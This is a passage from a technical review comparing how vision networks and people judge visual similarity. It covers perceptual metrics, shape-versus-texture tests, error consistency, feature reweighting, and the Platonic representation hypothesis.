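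DreamSim combines the vectors of three large vision networks: DINO, which learned from images without labels, and CLIP and OpenCLIP, which learned to match images with captions. Before tuning, it agreed with people on 90.8% of the NIGHTS triplets, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers then adjusted under 1% of the networks' parameters so that the variation people chose was closer to the reference by a set margin. This raised agreement to 96.2%.

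DreamSim's feature weights can't be read directly, so Fu and colleagues estimated them by altering the images and counting how often the metric's choice changed. Flipping the reference image had the least effect, and removing colour or shading had more. Replacing the foreground with noise had more effect than replacing the background. DreamSim puts more weight on colour than DINO and OpenCLIP do, but less than LPIPS does. These tests measure only DreamSim's responses, and people may respond to different things.

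Tuning on NIGHTS improved agreement with people on BAPPS but reduced it on THINGS. Fu and colleagues suggest that people making quick judgments focus on appearance more than on category. A simpler explanation is that all three images in a triplet come from the same prompt, so category rarely distinguishes them, and training on these triplets does little to preserve the weight a metric gives it. The unanimity rule also removes the cases that would be most informative about close trade-offs. If half of people care slightly more about pose and half about colour, the rule will exclude a triplet that pits pose against colour.

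People also weigh features differently depending on the question, which a single number can't capture. Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026), in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, collected about a million judgments in which people picked the odd one out based on a named aspect, such as lighting or pose. SSIM, LPIPS and DreamSim return the same result whichever aspect is named. Leading vision-language models can take the aspect as an instruction, but they still agreed with the human consensus much less than people did. Fine-tuning such a model on the collected judgments narrowed the gap considerably.

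For current backbones (the general-purpose vision networks that other systems build on), the answer to Google's question depends on the kind of difference between the images. DINO and OpenCLIP beat LPIPS on NIGHTS even before tuning, so the decline on BAPPS doesn't extend to differences in pose and layout. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that agreeing with people about broad categories is different from agreeing with them about fine perceptual detail. The study measured how well people could work out what the internal features of six vision transformers, including DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, respond to. Models that agreed with people about broad categories had more understandable features, but agreement on fine perceptual detail showed no such link, though six models are too few to settle the matter. In practice, researchers often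 report several metrics together. *Beyond Spatio-Temporal Priors* (2026), for example, uses LPIPS with the old AlexNet to measure perceptual similarity, and DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 to check whether a subject's identity is preserved.

### Shape against texture

A cue conflict test doesn't ask about similarity at all. Robert Geirhos and colleagues made the best-known one for *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture in the style of another, to combine the shape of one object with the texture of a different one. If a model labels a cat with elephant skin as a cat, it has followed shape, and if it answers "elephant", it has followed texture. The score, called shape bias, is

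shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Any other answer drops out of the calculation.

When shape and texture conflict, people follow shape about 96% of the time, according to the human reference value used in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026). ResNet-50, a standard convolutional neural network (CNN), which applies the same small filters across an image, followed texture on 70% to 80% of trials, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025). Geirhos and colleagues concluded that machine recognition relies too much on texture, and the result made shape bias a target for new training methods. For example, *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that networks rely more on shape if their training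 images follow the way human vision develops.

There are good reasons to doubt the exact figures for both models and people. Style transfer paints the texture over the background as well as the object, so the texture fills more of the image than the shape. When *Visual Anagrams* removed the texture from the background, the scores of ordinary networks rose about as much as they do after training on stylized images, a standard way to increase shape bias. Some of the apparent benefit of that training may therefore come from learning to ignore backgrounds.

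The human figure may be too high because many of the textures are hard to recognize. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in the images. Their answers agreed at 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. People who can't recognize a texture have little choice but to go by shape. The icons that people clicked to answer in the original experiment showed the outlines of objects, which could also have nudged them towards shape.

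Kim and colleagues point out that a model that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias as one that identifies 80% and 20%. A model can therefore raise its score just by getting worse at textures. The score also depends on which labels are allowed. The CNNs the researchers tested identified 4% of shapes and 21% of textures on average when all labels were allowed, and 20% and 30% when only a preselected set was considered. Calculated from these averages, the shape bias of the same networks on the same images is 16% in the first case and 40% in the second.

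Kim and colleagues built a replacement with separate scores for the two cues. It uses ten categories that people recognize mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognize mainly by texture, such as brain coral. The score is 1 if the correct label ranks first among all the model's labels, 1/2 if it ranks second, 1/3 if it ranks third, and so on. On these clearer images, CNNs identified 46% of shapes and 63% of textures. The 17-point gap is the same as on the original images with all labels allowed, but the networks recognized both cues far more often. The gap could partly reflect how hard the particular categories are.

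### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs, rather than setting cues against each other, and measured how much accuracy fell. To disrupt global shape, they cut each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid also disrupted local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. A smoothing filter that preserves edges reduced texture, and converting to grey removed colour. Twenty people and a range of networks sorted the altered images into 16 categories. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

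| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| Vision transformer | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

ResNet-50 lost nearly three-quarters of its accuracy when small pieces of the image were shuffled. Shuffling leaves most of the texture intact, so the network should have lost little accuracy if it recognized objects mainly by texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that older CNNs depend on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture.

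The comparison between columns is less reliable because the treatments differ in strength. By the researchers' measurements, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape, and this must explain some of the difference between 80 and 28. Comparing people with a network within one column is safer, since both saw the same images. But the researchers picked most of the photographs because a ResNet-50 was especially confident about them, and shuffling adds artificial edges that may confuse networks more than people.

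The two experiments also contradict each other less than their titles suggest, because cue conflict measures which cue a network favours, while suppression measures how well it performs without a cue. Suppose a network can recognize a fire engine by its colour alone or by its shape alone. Removing either cue would not stop it from recognizing the fire engine, so it would seem to depend on neither. A blue fire engine would still force it to favour one cue over the other.

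### Missing the same images

Two systems with the same accuracy can fail on entirely different images. In 2020, Geirhos and two colleagues proposed measuring this with error consistency, which uses a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement here means that both systems are right about an image or both are wrong. Chance agreement is what their accuracies alone would produce. Suppose a person labels 80 out of 100 images correctly, and three models label the same images:

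| | Both right | Only person right | Only model right | Both wrong | Agreement | By chance | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 72 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 84% | 68% | 0.50 |
| Model B | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 68% | 68% | 0.00 |
| Model C | 40 | 40 | 0 | 20 | 60% | 44% | 0.29 |

Models A and B are both 80% accurate, but only A tends to find the same images hard as the person does. Model C misses every image that the person misses, but its kappa is well below A's because it also misses 40 others. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) shows that if two accuracies differ by d, kappa can be at most (1 − d)²/(1 + d²). For model C, d is 0.4 and the limit is 0.31. Pairs of people reach about 0.39 on the usual benchmark of distorted images, so a model with an accuracy gap this large could not match them even if its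 mistakes were very human-like. A rise in error consistency may therefore just reflect a rise in accuracy.

Shared response biases can also raise kappa. If two networks overuse the answer "dog", both will get the dogs right and miss many other animals, even if they process the images differently. Qian and colleagues found that such biases largely explained why earlier studies had reported very high consistency between networks.

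Decision variable correlation compares how strongly two systems' responses favor one category over another, rather than whether their answers are right or wrong. For a pair of categories such as cars and planes, the method compresses each system's responses to 25 dimensions and finds the direction that best separates the two categories. Each image's position along this direction measures how car-like or plane-like it is to that system. The method then correlates the two systems' positions separately for cars and for planes. Across the whole set, any two systems that can tell the categories apart would correlate. To correct for noise, the method splits each system's neurons or units into two halves and checks how well the halves agree.

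Qian and colleagues applied this to recordings from the visual areas of two macaques that had looked at 3,200 images. The two monkeys correlated with each other at 0.57. The monkeys and 43 ImageNet networks correlated at 0.29 on average, and more accurate networks tended to be less similar to the monkeys (a correlation of −0.70). Networks trained on larger datasets averaged only 0.24. Google's result for image patches went in the same direction, with a very different kind of data. However, the 0.57 comes from one pair of animals, with about 100 neurons recorded in each. The monkeys also viewed the images without sorting them, so the "decisions" come from the researchers' classifier rather than the animals.

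### Passing one test and failing another

Each of these tests leaves something out, so a good score on one doesn't guarantee a good score on the next.

| Test | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on BAPPS or NIGHTS | Which of two visual changes counts as larger | Any feature that the images have in common, such as category |
| Cue conflict | Which of two cues decides the label | How well the model recognizes either cue, and all other cues |
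| Cue suppression | How well the model copes without a cue | Which cue it favours when both are present |
| Error consistency | Whether two systems miss the same images | Which features cause the mistakes |
| Decision variable correlation | Whether two systems order images within a category alike | How either system actually reaches its decisions |

CLIP is an example of how much results can differ between tests. In Burgert and colleagues' experiment, it came closest to people, nearly matching them in every column. Qian and colleagues included it among the networks with larger training sets that they compared with monkeys, and as a group those networks matched the monkeys less closely than ordinary ImageNet networks did. CLIP may therefore cope with missing cues about as well as people do and still differ from a primate brain in which cars it treats as most like planes.

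The tests sometimes agree. Chang Ortega and colleagues trained versions of one network that differed only in the balance between learning to label images and learning to model what images look like in general. On all six comparisons with people, including BAPPS, cue conflict and error consistency, a mixture of the two did better than either alone. Researchers can also use controversial stimuli, which are images chosen because two models make opposite predictions about them, instead of a fixed set that both models might pass for different reasons.

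## The view that vision models give features the wrong weights

Vision models often rate similarity differently from people. One explanation is that the models have learned the features people use but give them the wrong weights. Lukas Muttenthaler, Martin Hebart, Andrew Lampinen and their co-authors have produced most of the evidence for this explanation. The DreamSim results, from a group that included Phillip Isola, also fit it, since a small adjustment to existing networks was enough to bring their similarity ratings closer to people's.

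*Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models pick the cat because they depend more on superficial features such as background colour and texture. Lampinen and Greff add that a system that can identify hundreds of makes of car might still miss that cars and airplanes are both large vehicles made mostly of metal.

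If this explanation is right, changing only the feature weights should make a network agree with people much more often, even about images not used to choose those weights. Researchers should also be able to name the features that count for too much or too little.

### Reweighting a network's units

In *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017) ran an early test with six sets of 120 photographs. Five sets each showed one kind of thing, such as animals or furniture, and the sixth mixed many kinds. More than 1,200 people rated the similarity of pairs from the same set on a scale from 0 to 10. Each of the 7,140 pairs in a set received ten ratings.

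The researchers then gave every unit in a network its own weight. The similarity of images i and j becomes

s_ij = Σ w_k f_ik f_jk

where f_ik is the activation of unit k for image i, and w_k is the unit's weight. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary dot product. To find better weights, they used ridge regression, which looks for the weights that best reproduce the human ratings but penalizes large ones. The penalty was necessary because VGG, the network that matched people best, has 4,096 units in the layer they used.

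The table shows how much of the variation in human ratings VGG's similarities explained. The "new pairs" column gives results for pairs left out when fitting the weights, although their images could appear in pairs used for fitting. The "new images" column gives results for images left out of the fitting altogether.

| | Original weights | Fitted weights, new pairs | Fitted weights, new images | Reliability of human ratings |
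|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 58% | 84% | 74% | 90% |
| Automobiles | 51% | 79% | 58% | 83% |
| Fruits | 27% | 53% | 36% | 57% |
| Furniture | 19% | 67% | 35% | 65% |
| Vegetables | 27% | 52% | 35% | 62% |
| Mixed | 37% | 72% | 54% | 70% |

On average, the fitted weights raised the figure from 37% to 68% for new pairs, but only to 49% for new images. About three-fifths of the gain for new pairs therefore came from having already fitted other pairs with the same images. The remaining gain is still good evidence for the explanation, because agreement rose in all six sets even though fitting one weight per unit is a crude method.

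Peterson and colleagues also tested the new weights on a task that didn't involve ratings. They had a program sort 120 new images of each kind into two, three or four groups, using either the original similarities or the reweighted ones. Participants then tried to learn the groups by guessing where each image belonged and being told whether they were right. Participants did better with the groups based on the reweighted similarities. Among the animals, for example, the new weights stopped the program from grouping primates with four-legged animals.

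Weights fitted to one kind of thing worked badly for another. Weights fitted to animals explained only 2% of the variation in furniture ratings, compared with 19% for the original weights. One reason is that photographs of animals contain little information about the units that matter for furniture. Another is that people comparing only fruits probably attend to features that would hardly count in a mixed set, a shift that Nosofsky's attention weights allow for. VGG learned to tell apart 1,000 very different categories, so it may disagree with people partly because they judged narrower sets of things.

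Peterson and colleagues also report that weights fitted to five of the sets explained between 53% and 63% of the variation in the sixth. This is hard to reconcile with their other results. Weights fitted to the five other sets explained 62% of the variation in the furniture set, but weights fitted to furniture photographs explained only 35% of the variation for new furniture images.

### What changes a network's agreement with people

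The 2022 study by Muttenthaler and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.099 between how well a wide range of networks labelled ImageNet photographs and how often they matched human choices on the THINGS triplets. This suggests that poor weights are not just a symptom of a weak network, because better networks would then agree with people more.

Networks with different architectures but the same training objective had similar odd-one-out accuracies, even though some labelled photographs much better than others. When the researchers kept the architecture fixed (a ResNet-50) and varied the objective, the odd-one-out accuracies differed substantially. The number of parameters made no clear difference.

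Among networks trained without labels, SimCLR and MoCo-v2 agreed with people most. Their training pulls together the representations of two altered versions of the same image and pushes those of different images apart. Barlow Twins, SwAV and VICReg, which don't push different images apart in this way, labelled ImageNet photographs more accurately but agreed with people less.

Networks trained on images with captions, or on much larger collections of labelled photographs, also generally matched people better than networks trained on ImageNet alone, although this was clearer after a linear transformation. Most of these patterns also held for the two datasets in which people arranged pictures on a screen, so they don't depend on the odd-one-out task.

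As a control, Muttenthaler and colleagues built a second set of triplets from CIFAR-100, a collection of small labelled images, and used its broad categories instead of people's choices to define the right answer. On these triplets, odd-one-out accuracy was highly correlated with ImageNet accuracy. Better classifiers are therefore better at finding the odd one out when the categories are fixed, but ImageNet accuracy is only weakly correlated with matching the choices people make when nobody tells them which features to use.

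### Whether the features are there to reweight

A network may agree poorly with humans because it underweights a feature or because it never learned that feature. To tell these cases apart, Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a full linear transformation to human choices and tested it on objects left out of the fitting. The networks trained on captions, and one trained on about three billion labelled images, all reached between 60% and 61.5% agreement, against a noise ceiling of about 67%.

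The transformation also improved agreement on the two arrangement datasets, although it was fitted only to THINGS triplets. Those datasets involved different people, pictures and tasks from THINGS. This is better evidence than the improvement on THINGS itself, because a transformation fitted only to quirks of the THINGS judgments would not have helped on the other datasets. Researchers disagree about whether improvement after fitting proves that the original weights were wrong.

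The researchers then examined one kind of feature at a time by sorting the triplets by the human dimension that contributed most to the similarity of the matching pair. They kept only triplets where VICE had predicted the human choice correctly, so that a perfect score was possible. When the matching pair were vehicles, the networks trained on captions were among the worst before the transformation. After it, these networks and the one trained on three billion images did best on almost every dimension. We would expect this from networks that have the right information but use it in the wrong proportions.

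Even after the transformation, however, networks trained on ImageNet did much worse on sports-related objects than networks trained on captions or on far more images. The networks' vectors generally predicted the most important human dimensions well (an R² above 0.7 for most networks) and the less important ones less well. Some features therefore seem to be missing or hard to extract, and changing the weights would not fix that.

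Newer networks show a similar division. For several of them, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, fitted a linear transformation to THINGS choices. Accuracy rose from 40.6% to 61.0% for CapPa, which learned to write captions, and from 43.2% to 61.5% for SigLIP, which learned to match images with captions. It rose only from 34.8% to 44.4% for ViT-L, a large ImageNet classifier. The method penalizes transformations that do much more than rescale the vectors, so a less restricted one might have raised ViT-L's accuracy further. On these results, though, the idea that networks have the right features with the wrong weights fits CapPa and SigLIP much better than it fits ViT-L.

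### Appearance and meaning

To find out which features networks weigh too heavily, Mahner and colleagues compared the 68 dimensions behind human odd-one-out choices with the 70 behind VGG-16's. Two raters from the laboratory looked at the images that scored highest on each dimension and, without knowing whether the dimension came from people or the network, classed it as semantic (about what kind of thing an object is or what it is for), visual, a mixture, or unclear. They agreed on 82% of ratings, and a third rater settled the rest.

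Semantic dimensions clearly dominated in people, with only a few mixed ones. Visual and mixed dimensions made up a larger share of the network's dimensions than of the human ones. Only 5 of the 68 human dimensions and 6 of the network's 70 were unclear.

VGG-16 dates from 2014, so Mahner and colleagues repeated the analysis on ResNet-50, DenseNet, CLIP and a ResNet-50 trained with the Barlow Twins method. All four relied more on visual features than people did. The bias was smaller in CLIP, which suggests that learning from captions reduces it but doesn't remove it. Within VGG-16, the bias was strongest in the early layers and weakest in the layer just before the output. The researchers also checked the raters' labels using word vectors learned from text alone. These predicted the semantic dimensions better than the visual ones, and for human dimensions the researchers could use them to separate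 the two kinds with up to 90% accuracy.

A dimension could be common without having much effect on choices. Mahner and colleagues therefore took 10 million triplets, removed one dimension at a time, and recalculated how likely each object was to be the odd one out. For people, the dimension with the largest effect was usually semantic, even more often than in the simple count. For VGG-16, visual and mixed dimensions had more influence. In a sizable share of triplets, the person and the network made the same choice based on different dimensions. Odd-one-out accuracy counts these as agreement, so it can make a network's weights look more human than they are.

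The THINGS instructions probably didn't bias the comparison with networks, even though they told people to focus on the object and a network processes the whole image. Mahner and colleagues showed 300 triplets to two new groups, telling one to focus on the object and the other to focus on the entire image. The two groups' choices agreed with each other (0.872) about as well as choices within the object-focused group did (0.874).

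A harder objection to answer is that people may also rely mainly on visual features when they recognize an object at a glance, and use what they know about it only when asked to compare it with other things. The study would then be comparing how a network recognizes objects with how people reflect on them. Mahner and colleagues accept that this is possible, but reply that the network would still be a poor model of how people judge similarity. That is true, but it would no longer follow that the network sees objects less well than people do.

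### Tests on altered images

People can easily misname a dimension when they look at only a few pictures. To test the names, Mahner and colleagues first needed a way to score new images on each dimension. They fitted a linear regression that predicted each of the 70 dimensions from VGG-16's units, and it explained more than 75% of the variance in every dimension.

They then changed one property of a photograph at a time. They turned a white toilet black, made a set of bottles more curved, and replaced the background of a picture of a manhole. The scores usually rose or fell as the dimensions' names suggested they should. They also used an image generator to produce pictures that scored as high as possible on a given dimension, and the pictures looked like what the dimension's name described.

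A direct comparison showed that VGG-16's features match people's less closely than these tests might suggest. The best-matched pair of dimensions correlated at 0.80, and the correlations fell gradually across the other pairs. Even good matches had odd exceptions. People's animal dimension was high for animals of all kinds, but the network's was very low for some animals and high for cages, mesh and various natural objects. A dimension for string-like things also included objects that were nothing like string.

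The weighted distance assumes that both observers have the same feature and differ only in how much it counts, but their features may differ too. If the network's nearest equivalent to "animal" is a mixture of animals and wire mesh, increasing its weight would also make cages count for more. A linear transformation could help if it separates animals from wire mesh, but that is a bigger correction than changing a single weight.

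### Close and distant relatives

In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) argue that vision models capture similarities between closely related things, such as breeds of dog, but handle relations between distant ones, such as dogs and fish, much less systematically. They report that ViT-B, a standard image classifier, represents lizards as close to some plants and fruits. A lizard on a branch has the colour and texture of the leaves around it, while its similarities to a dog are less visible.

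A plausible reason is that training rewards a classifier for separating lizards from every other category. As long as it can tell lizards from ferns, training penalizes it little for representing the two as similar, and rewards it little for representing lizards as more similar to dogs.

Nearly all the triplets in THINGS compare three different sorts of object, so it is poorly suited to testing this idea. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore collected a new dataset, Levels, with odd-one-out choices from 473 people on three kinds of triplet. Coarse triplets contain images from three different categories, fine triplets contain three images from the same category, and class-boundary triplets contain two images from one category and one from another. The images come from ImageNet, which has many labels for dog breeds, so the researchers first merged its labels into 717 broader groups and sampled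 evenly from those.

Five people judged each triplet. Human agreement is the share of answers that matched the majority of the other four, and a model's score is the share of triplets on which it matched the majority of all five. The table gives percentages for models not trained on human similarity judgments. Guessing would score 33%.

| | Coarse | Fine | Class boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, small classifier | 40 | 51 | 92 |
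| ViT-B, medium classifier | 36 | 46 | 89 |
| ViT-L, large classifier | 35 | 41 | 94 |
| CapPa, learned to write captions | 43 | 49 | 70 |
| SigLIP, learned to match captions | 47 | 53 | 82 |
| DINOv1, learned without labels | 52 | 63 | 90 |
| DINOv2, learned without labels | 57 | 58 | 90 |
| Human agreement | 62 | 66 | 89 |

ViT-L shows the problem most clearly. It distinguishes categories very well, with the best score of all on class boundaries. But it was barely better than guessing on coarse triplets, so its distances between categories have almost nothing to do with how people relate them. Larger classifiers had lower coarse and fine scores, which fits the earlier finding that scale alone doesn't help.

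A model can score higher than the human figures, because the majority of a group is more predictable than one person. Networks that the same researchers later trained on human-like judgments scored 66% to 69% on coarse triplets. The real gap is therefore somewhat larger than the difference between the models' scores and the bottom row.

On fine triplets, where all three images come from the same category, every model except DINOv1 scored at least eight points below human agreement. This doesn't fully fit the argument that models are good at close relations and bad only at distant ones. The Levels data support the claim that models handle distant relations badly, but they show that models handle close ones well only when the task is to spot which image belongs to a different category.

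Even the classifiers' success on class-boundary triplets may be partly due to the choice of images, because those triplets test the same ImageNet labels the classifiers had learned. Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested four older architectures trained either on ImageNet or on Ecoset, a collection designed to reflect the objects people meet in everyday life. On class-boundary triplets, the ImageNet version of ResNet-50 scored 92% and the Ecoset version 64%. On coarse triplets, the Ecoset version did better for three of the four architectures, but no Ecoset version scored above 46%. More natural categories may help a little with distant relations, but they don't solve the problem.

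People took a median of 3.25 seconds on coarse triplets and 2.04 seconds on class-boundary ones, and they tended to be slower when they disagreed more. A model that weighed features as people do should be least certain about the triplets that took people longest. Muttenthaler and colleagues measured a model's uncertainty by how evenly it spread its probabilities over the three possible pairs. On coarse triplets, the correlation between this uncertainty and response times ranged from −0.01 to 0.18, so the triplets people found hard were mostly not the ones the models were uncertain about. On class-boundary triplets, the correlation ranged from 0.21 to 0.43.

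The researchers also tested two multimodal language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the Levels questions. They showed each model three pictures and asked which was least similar to the others. The models scored almost the same on class-boundary triplets, with 89.9% for 2.5 Pro and 89.2% for 2.0 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better on fine triplets (61.3% against 58.8%) and clearly better on coarse ones (61.3% against 55.0%).

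These scores come from answers in words, not distances between vectors, so they don't measure how the models weigh features internally. A model could answer correctly by naming the three objects and reasoning about them, even if its image vectors placed the lizard next to the fern. Both models are also old now. Still, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat every vision model in the table above on coarse triplets, the kind of comparison that is hardest for vision models. Its biggest improvement over Gemini 2.0 Flash was also on coarse triplets.

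## The view that better models will converge without human data

A model's feature weights might differ from people's only because the model is too small or its training too narrow. If so, larger models or broader training would close the gap without human similarity judgments. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) gives the main argument for expecting this. It proposes that neural networks trained with different data and objectives are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality".

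The Platonic representation hypothesis is named after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and a network that learns from enough of either should recover the same world behind them. Models would then agree with one another. To conclude that they will also agree with people, we have to assume that human minds have approached the same representation of the world.

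### What the hypothesis predicts

Huh and colleagues describe a representation by its similarity matrix, so if the hypothesis held exactly, fully converged models would weigh features identically. Their main test is less strict. For each item, they find its nearest neighbours in each of two models and calculate the share that appears in both sets.

Among 78 vision models, those that solved more of a varied set of visual tasks had more neighbours in common, while the weak models differed from one another in many ways. The researchers then gave vision models pictures from Wikipedia and language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. The highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that counts as strong or weak agreement. With ten neighbours and about a thousand items,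 chance would give 0.01, so the overlap is real, but more than eight in ten neighbours still differ.

Proponents of this view give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so broad training leaves models less room to differ. Larger networks are more likely to find the best solution available. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, which should stop large ones from using their extra capacity to differ from one another.

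Their mathematical argument concerns contrastive learners, which learn to tell observations that occur close together from random pairs. In an idealized world, the similarity of a and b in such a network ends up equal, apart from a constant, to their pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

Here P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. If strawberries and bananas occur together ten times as often as chance would predict, their PMI is log 10, or about 2.3, while strawberries and toy cars have a PMI of 0 if they occur together as often as chance would predict. The weights of food and colour would then depend on how well each feature predicts which things occur together. If a picture and a sentence both identify an event completely, the same probabilities apply to both, and vision and language models should arrive at the same similarities.

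Real pictures and sentences don't identify events completely. Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which would be hard to convey in a photograph. They suggest that models may converge only as far as their inputs carry the same information. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions brought language models closer to vision models.

### Whether people share the picture

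Huh and colleagues argue that brains and networks face the same problem of extracting structure from images, text and sounds. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses this argument to predict that, if brains share the ideal representation, larger models, models with more varied training and multimodal models should all match brain data better.

Even if models do converge, there is reason to doubt that they will weigh features as people do. Co-occurrence statistics describe the world, but people's weights presumably also depend on what they need. An edible mushroom and a poisonous one can look alike and grow in the same wood, but the difference matters a great deal to someone picking mushrooms to eat. Huh and colleagues also mention that developers often try to build systems that reason and perform like people, so models might become more human-like for reasons that have little to do with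 the structure of reality.

### Neighbours and distances

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of the apparent convergence comes from how similarity is measured. When networks have many units relative to the number of test items, even unrelated representations get a CKA score above zero. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score.

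To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, recalculated the score many times, and set the zero point near the top of the shuffled scores. If the real score is 0.40 and the zero point is 0.30, the corrected score is (0.40 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30), or 0.14. When they applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation between shared neighbours and ability stayed near 0.85. Better models increasingly agreed on which items were close together, but not on the distances between them.

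This difference is important for feature weights because two models can have the same nearest neighbours and quite different weights. In the example of the strawberry, banana and toy car, one observer might give red a weight of 0.2 and food 0.8, while another gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The banana is the strawberry's nearest neighbour for both. But the strawberry's squared distance to the car is four times its squared distance to the banana for the first observer, and only one and a half times for the second.

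The agreement on neighbours also looks coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) increased the number of items from 1,024 to millions. Agreement between vision and language models dropped when the number of neighbours stayed small and fixed, but it stayed stable when the researchers counted the nearest 1% of items as neighbours. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the drop is at least partly an effect of scale, because ten neighbours out of millions are much closer to the item than ten out of a thousand. That is true, but agreement between models of the same modality stayed stable under the same test, so scale doesn't seem to explain the whole drop.

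Some similarity between models may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones. Training made these models less alike, so much of their resemblance must come from their shared architecture.

### Dimensions that many vision models share

The most detailed evidence that models become more humanlike as they converge comes from *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026). They used 22,248 photographs of the THINGS objects and broke down the similarity matrix of each of 162 vision models into 50 dimensions. The method works like SPoSE but fits a model's similarities directly instead of its choices.

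A dimension's universality score measures how consistently it reappears in other models. Each dimension is a list of 22,248 numbers, one per photograph. For every pair of models, an algorithm matches their 50 dimensions one to one to maximize total similarity. The similarity of two matched dimensions is the squared cosine between their lists. A dimension's score is its average similarity to its matches in the other 161 models, corrected for chance by shuffling the photographs. A score of 0 means chance agreement, and 1 means the dimension reappears perfectly in every other model.

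The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Separate runs of the method on one model typically matched at about 0.84, so even the most universal dimension was well short of what was possible. People who looked at the top-scoring photographs could not interpret 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with only 4% of the most universal ones. They judged that 80% of the most universal dimensions reflected a shared kind of object or concept, sometimes along with a shared appearance.

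Models with more universal dimensions also predicted human odd-one-out choices better, with a correlation of 0.76 across the 162 models. The correlation was 0.74 for predicting recordings from the inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognizing objects, of two macaques. Within each model, the more universal half of the dimensions matched 42% of human choices, and the other half matched 37%. These results support the idea that people and models share some structure, though 42% is only about a quarter of the way from chance to the noise ceiling.

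Universality had almost no correlation with a model's number of parameters (0.08) or its ImageNet accuracy (−0.04). Models trained on a larger version of ImageNet scored no higher than matched models trained on the standard one. The variety of training data may matter more than its quantity, since networks trained on one narrow visual task had low scores, and a network trained only on faces scored about half as high as similar networks trained on varied objects. Both results fit the argument that broad training leaves models less room to differ.

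The most telling result for feature weights comes from Mahner and colleagues, who removed each dimension in turn and measured how much worse the rest reproduced the model's similarity matrix. Universal dimensions mattered no more than idiosyncratic ones (a correlation of 0.01). So models converge to some extent on which features they have, but they don't give the shared features more weight than the idiosyncratic ones.

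The researchers also compared nine models before and after AligNet, which further trains models on human-like similarity judgments. Universality rose in eight of the nine, and the models as a group got better at predicting human choices and the macaque recordings. This suggests that human similarity judgments are close to what the models have in common, as the Platonic view would predict. But ordinary training had not brought the models to that point, and they moved closer only after training that used information about human judgments.

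### Human-like dimensions in language models

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested models that had no training on the odd-one-out task. They gave about 4.7 million THINGS triplets to ChatGPT-3.5, as object names with short descriptions, and to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, as photographs. They used SPoSE to find 66 dimensions behind each model's choices.

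Of these dimensions, 31 of ChatGPT-3.5's and 42 of Gemini's correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension. This threshold is lenient, since two dimensions that correlate at 0.4 share only 16% of their variance. Still, animals, food and technology were clearly important dimensions for both models and for people, and the models' similarities matched people's better than those of the purely visual networks did.

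The differences were mainly in dimensions of visual appearance. People had separate dimensions for red, white and black, while ChatGPT-3.5 had no colour dimensions and Gemini had none specifically for red or black, even though it received the photographs. Both models also split categories more finely than people did, for example by separating vegetables from other food. VGG-16, by contrast, relied on visual features more than people do. These results show that vision and language models start on opposite sides of human weights. Both could in principle move closer to those weights, but the results don't show whether they do.

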